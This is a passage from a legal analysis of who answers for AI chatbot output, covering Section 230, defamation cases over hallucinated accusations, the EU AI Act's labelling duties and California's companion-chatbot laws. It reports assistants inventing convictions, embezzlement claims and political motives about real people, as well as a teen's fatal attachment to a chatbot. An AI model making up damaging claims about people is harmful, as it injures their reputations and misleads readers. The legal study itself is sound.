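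Section 230 may help Tom more than it helps Meta, because it protects users as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. If Tom forwarded the assistant's reply unchanged, he could argue that Meta was the other information content provider. He would lose that argument if he retold the story in his own words.

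### The arguments for immunity

One argument for protecting generated text is that a model learns everything it writes from other people's words, so its output is ultimately information that others provided. This argument works for a reply that closely reproduces a web page, but not for Marsh's conviction, which no page mentioned. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, an article by a lawyer who represents a plaintiff in one of these cases, repeats a reply from Eugene Volokh, the law professor who has written most about AI libel, that people also build their sentences out of words they have heard and are still liable for defamation.

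Another argument relies on decisions that protect neutral tools. Federal appeals courts have held that Section 230 covers algorithms that recommend users' posts, including Facebook's in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), expects courts to keep extending the protection as far as they can. But a recommendation algorithm decides who sees a post that already exists, whereas an assistant writes its answers. Even the protection for recommendations has become less certain, since another appeals court denied it to TikTok's in 2024.

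The policy argument is the most serious one. Congress feared that companies liable for everything that passed through their services would censor heavily or close them. A provider facing unlimited liability for an assistant's answers might likewise make it refuse any question that named a person.

Spill's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* reproduces a post in which Volokh argues that immunity for generated text would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Munich court gave the same answer about Google's summaries. The fault rules also reduce the danger to providers, because negligence law does not require perfection. Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, agrees that it does not protect AI companies, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. A former legislator's view does not bind a court, but Cox's matches the statute's text.

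Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to settle the question, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. A court can infer little from the bill's failure, because lawmakers could have opposed it for reasons unrelated to what Section 230 already means.

### What American courts have decided about Section 230

The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images from the scammers' instructions. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in March to apply Section 230. Seeborg wrote that the tool would not have produced the text without the scammers, but "that language is still the creation of Meta".

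On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, the judge dismissed a similar claim in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. Together, the rulings distinguish the two claims as the material-contribution test suggests. They also answer an argument Meta might make against Marsh, that Tom prompted the reply, since the scammers in *Bouck* had supplied far more of the message than Tom did.

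*Bouck* is only a district court's ruling on allegations, and the plaintiffs lost in June. Because they argued that Meta helped to make the false statements, theirs was in effect a securities fraud case, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

As of August 2026, no court had squarely decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers, and Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) called the question an issue of first impression. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that judges have become more reluctant to grant immunity at the start of a case. When Google asked a Delaware court in 2025 to dismiss a libel suit over its chatbots, it made three arguments, none of them based on Section 230.

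### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American libel case about a chatbot to reach judgment was a clear win for the provider, OpenAI. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

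The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, which Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful provider would have done differently. Releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes was not negligent in itself, since that rule would amount to strict liability. Nor was there actual malice, because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors.
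- **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Marsh's case differs on each ground. The four friends do not know the accusation is false, and they asked because they needed the answer. Tom may have seen a warning when he first used Meta AI, but Ines, Maya and Jakub may never have opened the assistant. A warning to the person who asks may not reach everyone who reads the answer, so disclaimers protect a provider less in a group than in a direct chat. Goldman points out that if standard disclaimers were always enough, no libel claim over a chatbot could succeed.

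Marsh could try to supply the evidence of negligence that Walters did not, for example by showing that other assistants decline questions about a private person's criminal record or search for a source before answering. Meta would reply that it followed industry practice. This argument favours the largest companies because, as Goldman observes, their practice largely sets the standard.

The small audience need not defeat his claim for damages. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without proof of actual malice because the report was not a matter of public concern. It is debatable whether a neighbour's supposed theft is a matter of public concern, but a private message about who should store four bicycles has much in common with that report.

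### Wolf River Electric and Starbuck

Two later cases are better tests of the law. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in March 2025 after Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Customers cancelled contracts after reading this, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

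The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and can point to lost business. One customer gave up a $150,000 contract, and the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The only significant ruling so far is procedural. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline to move it to federal court.

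Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 after Meta AI falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and the parties settled that August. He then sued Google for 22 statements made by its AI tools, including invented convictions and accusations of sexual assault. According to Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages, but did not argue that the statements were true.

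The dispute over publication in Starbuck's suit against Google shows how hard it is for an outsider to learn who has read an assistant's answers. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that two people had asked him about them. He also cited a chatbot output that gave the number of recipients as 2,843,917. Google objected that a plaintiff who calls a chatbot unreliable cannot rely on its output as evidence. On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss any part of the case and found the allegations of publication sufficient.

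Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that chatbot output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not establish that point. Delaware's standard at this stage is also low, requiring only that a claim be possible. Before the statements in the suit appeared, Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, corresponded with a Google employee, and written twice to the company's lawyers. Such repeated notice is a plausible way to prove recklessness when no employee reads the output.

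Starbuck's other theory of actual malice is weaker. He alleges that the chatbot attributed its falsehoods to a deliberate bias against Google's political opponents. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this approach "sensational". A model that invents criminal convictions can also invent a motive, so its answer is very weak evidence of what anyone at Google intended.

### The German rulings

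Under German law, a person whose reputation is under attack can get an order to stop without showing that the speaker was at fault, although a claim for money generally requires fault.

In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court issued a temporary injunction against xAI over a post by its assistant, Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). Replying to a user on X, Grok had posted that Campact, a campaigning association, drew a large share of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any public money, and xAI offered no evidence that it did. The court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on Grok's account, even though an AI had written it. The court thought users might give the statement extra weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

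In its May 2026 judgment against Google over AI Overviews, LG München I treated Google as directly responsible because the summary had its own wording and structure, and because only Google could influence the algorithm. The court also rejected the defence that readers could check the linked sources. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front-page headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article inside corrects the impression. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to verify every answer.

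The Munich court also put the burden of proof on Google for the most damaging factual claims. Meta would therefore have to prove that Marsh had a conviction. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google planned to appeal.

Both cases concerned text that the general public could see, but the Hamburg reasoning still fits the group mention well because the reply appears under the name Meta AI. German courts give people some freedom to speak candidly among close family and friends. That could protect Ines if she voiced her own suspicion, but a company that supplies a chatbot to strangers could hardly claim the same freedom.

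### Is the answer protected speech?

A publisher can also invoke freedom of speech, but a provider that does so has to explain whose speech the answer is. The leading American decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, partly because users have a right to receive speech.

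In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of the claims continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

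The argument against First Amendment protection is that speech expresses a person's thought, and no person thought that Marsh was a convict. The argument for protection is that Tom's interest in learning about insurance does not depend on whether a human wrote the explanation, and that a government free to censor assistants could control much of what people learn. The second argument justifies protecting assistants against censorship, but it gives little reason to protect an invented conviction, since the First Amendment allows defamation claims even against human speakers.

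The Munich court accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave this less weight because the summary came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The court regarded the feature mainly as a commercial activity.

Free-speech arguments can also undermine a claim to immunity under Section 230. A company that calls the assistant's answers its own expression has more or less conceded that they are not information from "another" provider, as the immunity requires. A company can avoid this contradiction by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

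### The assistant as a product

Some plaintiffs treat the assistant as a defective product instead of arguing over whether its provider is a publisher. Suits over companion chatbots typically allege a dangerous design and a failure to warn, often alongside negligence, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This approach seeks to hold the provider responsible for how it designed the assistant, even though it does not choose each reply.

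Product liability is hard to apply to an assistant because the dangerous part may be its words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. A missing age check is part of the product's design, whereas a false sentence about Marsh is much closer to the ideas in the mushroom book.

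In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. The court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the company refuses to do so or, in some circumstances, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company cannot exclude its liability by contract.

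These rules would help someone whom an assistant had physically harmed, but they are of little use to Marsh. The Directive provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not for damage to reputation. Marsh might have a claim if the accusation made him clinically ill, though he would still have to show that an untrue statement counts as a safety defect.

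Even for physical harm, it is unclear how far the Directive covers an assistant's advice. Its recitals distinguish software, which is a product, from information, which is not. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Meta could compare a wrong answer from its assistant to that column. The injured person would do better to compare the assistant to a faulty measuring instrument, because the software generates the answer while the customer is using it, and its function is to produce reliable answers. The first courts to apply the new Directive will have to choose between these comparisons.

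### What each label brings

| | Publisher | Maker of a product | Intermediary for others' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | In the US, negligence towards private people and actual malice towards public figures. In Germany, none for an order to stop | None in the EU, but the claimant must prove a defect | In the EU, liability can begin once the company knows. In the US, Section 230 usually bars the claim |
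| Disclaimers | Can show that readers did not take the answer as fact | Clear warnings may make a product less defective, but EU law does not let a company contract out of liability | Rarely matter |
| Correction | Failing to request a retraction can cost an American claimant damages | A company can be liable for failing to supply safety updates | Removal after notice in the EU, generally no duty in the US |
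| Free speech | Available in principle, but weak for false statements of fact | Weak against complaints about design, stronger against complaints about content | Can protect decisions about what to carry |

Treating Meta as the publisher suits Marsh's complaint, because he objects to a statement and wants its readers to know that it is false. It also gives Meta reasonable defences. A prompt complaint to Meta would help Marsh in an American court, because a request for correction preserves his claim to damages in some states, and if Meta repeated the statement afterwards, that would look much more like negligence.

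A newspaper can print a correction for the readers who saw the mistake, but a correction in the bicycle group would not be enough for Marsh, because the model might repeat the accusation to the next neighbour who asked. In Germany he could also demand that Meta give a binding undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat it. The Munich court granted its order against Google even though the disputed summaries no longer appeared, partly because Google had given the publishers no such undertaking.

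## Laws that regulate the assistant as an AI system or a chatbot

A newer group of laws regulates the assistant as an AI system or chatbot, whichever app or website carries it, whereas defamation law applies to individual statements after they have done harm. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems in general, and several American states have passed laws on chatbots. Britain and Australia have instead extended online-safety laws that began with services connecting users to one another.

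Meta AI clearly falls under the AI Act, and it probably counts as a "companion chatbot" in California even though Meta offers it as a general assistant. The main duties are to tell people they are dealing with a machine and to protect children and people in crisis. These laws do not determine whether Meta may read Maya's messages, or whether it is legally responsible for what its model wrote about Peter Marsh.

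### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or recommendations. A language model that answers questions clearly meets this definition, but a bot that uses fixed rules to choose from fixed answers does not. An insurer's simple menu bot would therefore not be an AI system under the Act, although the German telecoms regulator would class it as a chatbot.

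The Act gives its duties to two main roles, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain:

- A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether users pay.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, meaning that it decides to use the system and for what purpose. People who use AI for purely personal reasons do not count.

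| Who answers Tom | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Meta | Arguably Meta as well, but not Tom, who asks for private reasons |
| ChatGPT in its own WhatsApp thread | OpenAI | Arguably OpenAI as well |
| A chatbot that the insurer had built under its own name | The insurer | The insurer |
| Meta's AI, answering for the insurer | Meta | The insurer |

The last row is debatable, because Tom sees only the insurer's name. Under the guidelines, the supplier keeps the provider's duties when another company uses its system without modifying it. If the insurer retrained the system on its own data and put it into service under its own name, the insurer would become the provider of a new system.

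Meta is neither a provider nor a deployer when it merely carries ChatGPT's replies. The guidelines exclude companies that only transmit or spread AI content others created, but encourage these companies to preserve any labels.

The roles also help determine who enforces the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The Office therefore supervises Meta AI and ChatGPT. A small company whose assistant runs on another company's model normally deals with a national authority.

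### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. The duty covers systems intended to interact directly with people, and a single question and answer counts as direct interaction. It applies to Meta AI in a direct chat. It also applies to Incognito Chat, because Meta can display a notice without reading the conversation.

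The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and Meta might argue that this applies because WhatsApp users already know what Meta AI is. But the European Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and would not let providers rely on it where the audience includes, as WhatsApp's does, children, elderly people or others who may find the interaction less obvious.

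The name "Meta AI" may not be enough by itself to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. The guidelines reject a notice that appears only in the terms of service, and they reject the bare word "assistant" as ambiguous. "Meta AI" is clearer, but someone who knows little about technology could take it for a company account run by staff. A plain sentence at the top of the thread would remove the doubt. That sentence would matter more if Meta released the test version in which users can give each AI conversation its own name and photo.

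One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the guidelines call for periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to form an attachment. Their examples include insurance, financial and health advice. This approach suits a specialised chatbot better than a general assistant, which may discuss a recipe and an insurance clause in the same thread. Meta would have to detect sensitive topics or send reminders to all users.

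The guidelines do not bind courts. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Readers who did not call the assistant

Tom tagged Meta AI, and Ines, Maya and Jakub read the reply. If Meta showed its notice only to Tom, when he first used the assistant, the other three might never have seen one.

This would be acceptable under a narrow reading of Article 50(1). The duty protects people who interact *directly* with the system, and the European Commission distinguishes them from people who are only exposed to its output. Ines has only read a message, so on this reading Meta owes her a notice when she first addresses the assistant herself.

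The wider reading is more convincing. The guidelines exclude indirect exposure, where another person passes on the AI's output, but in the group the assistant itself posts its reply to all four friends. Any of them can answer it, and under the guidelines an interaction can start with the AI's message. The information must also reach each new person at their own first interaction.

Meta cannot know in advance which of the friends will respond. The guidelines address a similar problem with AI agents, whose providers often cannot predict whom the agent will contact. Such an agent should identify itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. The equivalent for a group chat is a visible label on every reply. Someone who joined the group later and responded to an old message would then also know that an AI wrote it.

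The label does not help if Tom forwards the accusation to another neighbour as plain text, because Tom is then the sender and the Act does not require a private person to disclose where a message came from.

The provider of an agent that writes to people on its user's behalf must design it to disclose whom it acts for, as well as that it is an AI. If Ines's agent messages Jakub about dinner, for example, it must reveal that it is an AI acting for Ines. The duty does not cover messages between two agents that no human will read.

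Better labels could weaken a libel claim. Walters lost against OpenAI partly because the journalist who read the false answer had seen repeated warnings. If every reply in the bicycle group carried an AI label, Meta could argue that Ines, Maya and Jakub should have doubted the replies. But Article 50(1) requires a notice that a machine wrote the text, not a warning that the text may be false.

### Marking what the assistant writes

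Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detection available. Amendments by the European Parliament and Council gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Meta AI came to Europe in 2025, so its extension has just ended. Newer systems had to comply from the start.

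The duty treats the assistant's functions differently. According to the European Commission:

- **Summaries** need marking, because a summary changes the content of its source. Maya's digest of forty messages is covered even though only she reads it.
- **Rewriting** needs marking if it goes beyond minor corrections and changes style, structure and meaning. Fixing Maya's spelling does not count, but turning a sharp reply into a gentle one probably does.
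- **Translation** counts as a minor alteration and needs no marking.

Under the rule for rewriting, if Maya approves the gentler wording and sends it as her own, her friends could learn from the mark that a machine helped her. That would be an odd result in a private chat, but it often wouldn't happen, because plain text loses its metadata when someone copies it, and a watermark hidden in the choice of words needs a fairly long passage to work. Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible, which may be very little for a two-line message.

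The guidelines also exempt content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking is not feasible and users know that AI made it. Meta could try to use this exemption for Incognito Chat, but the guidelines' examples are video games and virtual reality, and a written answer is much easier to copy and pass on.

The AI Act is more lenient about translation than the Digital Services Act and American telecoms law. Under those two, translating messages during delivery could change Meta's legal position.

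Since 2 December the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so Meta needs effective safeguards on any assistant that makes realistic images.

### California's companion chatbots

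The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that

- has a natural language interface;
- gives adaptive, human-like responses; and
- is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

Meta AI in an ordinary direct chat has the first two features. The third depends on what the system can do, not on what its maker intended. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that a chatbot qualifies if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when prompted, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. A lonely person can talk to Meta AI every evening, and WhatsApp warns users that Meta may remember what they send.

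The legislature limited the law's breadth through exclusions, which would answer a possible objection from Meta that this reading makes the word "companion" meaningless because almost any capable language model can be friendly. The law excludes bots that companies use *only* for customer service, business operations, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. It also excludes limited video-game characters and some stand-alone voice devices. An insurer's chatbot is therefore exempt while it keeps to insurance, and a tool that only summarises messages is probably exempt as well. Meta AI does not qualify as a bot used only for these purposes because it will discuss nearly anything.

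Incognito Chat is harder to classify because it keeps nothing between sessions. If the ability to sustain a relationship is a requirement, as Eichen and Leong's reading suggests, the law covers the ordinary version but not the private one. But the words "including by" come before that ability in the statute, so it could be an example of meeting social needs rather than a requirement. In that case, a single long session might be enough for the law to apply.

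The law regulates "operators", a term that could cover Meta even when OpenAI supplies the chatbot. An operator is anyone who makes available a platform that allows users to engage with companion chatbots. If ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and people can talk to it in WhatsApp, then WhatsApp is literally such a platform. The AI Act has the opposite result because it exempts a company that merely transmits. A court might hesitate to hold a carrier responsible for another company's suicide-prevention protocol, but a plaintiff could reasonably argue from the wording that Meta is an operator.

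An operator must do the following:

- It must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The EU starts from the opposite position and requires notice unless the AI is obvious.
- It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service.
- It must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
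- From 1 July 2027 it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Most of these duties are compatible with the secure enclave, because software inside it can recognise a crisis and display a helpline number without informing Meta. For the yearly count, however, Meta would have to let the enclave release anonymous totals. The law would allow this because the reports must not contain personal information.

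### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces the part of SB 243 that protects minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July.

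Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it remains unclear whether Meta AI is covered, but the consequences of being covered are much greater. Under SB 243, the extra protections applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor. Under Adam's Law, operators must either determine each user's age or treat all users as children. According to Eichen and Leong, a chatbot inside an app will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. If the attorney general's proposed rules become final, asking users to state their age will not be enough where that signal is missing.

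An operator that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits. It must also turn off persistent memory and push notifications for children by default. Lecher adds that the law imposes time limits on minors' use.

The rule on emergencies matters most for a private assistant. Lecher describes an obligation to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but Eichen and Leong say the operator can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If Eichen and Leong are right, an assistant whose conversations Meta cannot read could still comply, because it can offer the crisis line from inside the enclave. A strict duty to alert parents would require some message to leave the enclave, so the child's conversation would no longer be wholly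 private.

### Other American laws

New York's definition is narrower. According to Baker McKenzie, it covers systems *designed* to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Meta AI mostly responds to users' questions, so it probably isn't covered. It could be covered if Meta made it start conversations by asking how users felt. New York would then require Meta to have a protocol for detecting signs of self-harm and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

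By contrast, a 2026 Colorado law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. That wording covers Meta AI whether or not it counts as a companion. The state's attorney general published draft rules in August, and largely the same age checks seem likely to meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

Several states also have disclosure laws. AGG's *AI Chatbot Compliance* lists California, Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, Texas and Utah. Some require notice at the start of the conversation, while others apply only if the user asks, the chatbot is trying to sell something, or the conversation concerns a regulated occupation such as healthcare. A general assistant may therefore have to give Tom notice in one state but not in another when he asks the same question about insurance.

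The main federal tool is still the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into how chatbots from Meta and other companies deal with children and teenagers. An inquiry creates no duties, but the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case against a company that described its assistant as safe for children without good grounds.

### Britain and Australia

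Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates "user-to-user services", where one user can encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. It exempts email, SMS and MMS but not messaging apps, so it covers WhatsApp's private chats. WhatsApp must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it.

Unusually, the Act also allows a bot to count as a "user" if it interacts with users' content and the service's provider does not control it. An outside assistant in a WhatsApp group could meet this test, but Meta AI cannot, because Meta controls it. Meta AI's replies could still be covered, since users' content includes anything they generate by applying an automated tool. When Tom tags Meta AI in the group, the reply could therefore count as his content. Under European platform law, by contrast, the reply comes from Meta.

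Ofcom, the regulator, took a similar approach in an open letter of November 2024. It treats chatbot output that users share with one another like any other user content, and it regards a chatbot that searches several websites as a possible search service. Neither category covers an answer in the direct chat that the model wrote without searching and only Tom sees. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. Those duties would cover Meta AI in both the direct chat and the group. They would still do little for Marsh, because the Act defines illegal content by reference to criminal offences, and defamation is a civil wrong.

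Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 applies to WhatsApp because its definition of "relevant electronic services" includes instant messaging. Since December 2024, industry standards under the Act have required such services to act against child abuse and terrorist material, without requiring them to weaken end-to-end encryption. Further codes took effect in March 2026 to keep pornography and material about self-harm away from children. These codes also cover AI companion chatbots, whose providers must check a user's age before allowing conversations involving such material. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot is less certain. Meta can reduce its legal risk by having its assistant refuse to provide this material to any user.

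### Do these laws make the older categories unnecessary?

The main argument for dropping the older categories is that the newer laws are much easier to apply. They can require Meta to label a reply without anyone first deciding whether Meta "transmits" or "hosts" it. The duty to disclose also covers Incognito Chat, where several of the Digital Services Act's duties make no sense.

The legislators rejected this idea. The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force with only limited exceptions. The European Commission adds that an AI label should not affect whether content is judged illegal. In California, the duties in SB 243 expressly apply in addition to those under other laws.

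Applying the newer laws also depends on the older categories. If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the AI Office supervises it regardless of who built the model, and starts by looking at the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. This rule therefore covers Meta AI only if it is part of such a service. The exemption for companies that only carry other people's AI content likewise requires distinguishing between carrying content and creating it.

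The newer laws do not address several problems in the bicycle group example. Meta could label the reply about Marsh, mark it for detection software and maintain a good crisis protocol, but four people would still believe that he had a conviction. Maya would know that a machine had summarised her chat, but not whether her friends' consent was necessary. OpenAI would have to identify ChatGPT as an AI in WhatsApp, but it would have to rely on competition law to gain access to the app.

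The chatbot laws work better, however, for problems such as emotional dependency, which worries Christel Schaldemose. California addresses this directly by restricting memory, notifications and long sessions for children, without having to decide whether the assistant is a platform.
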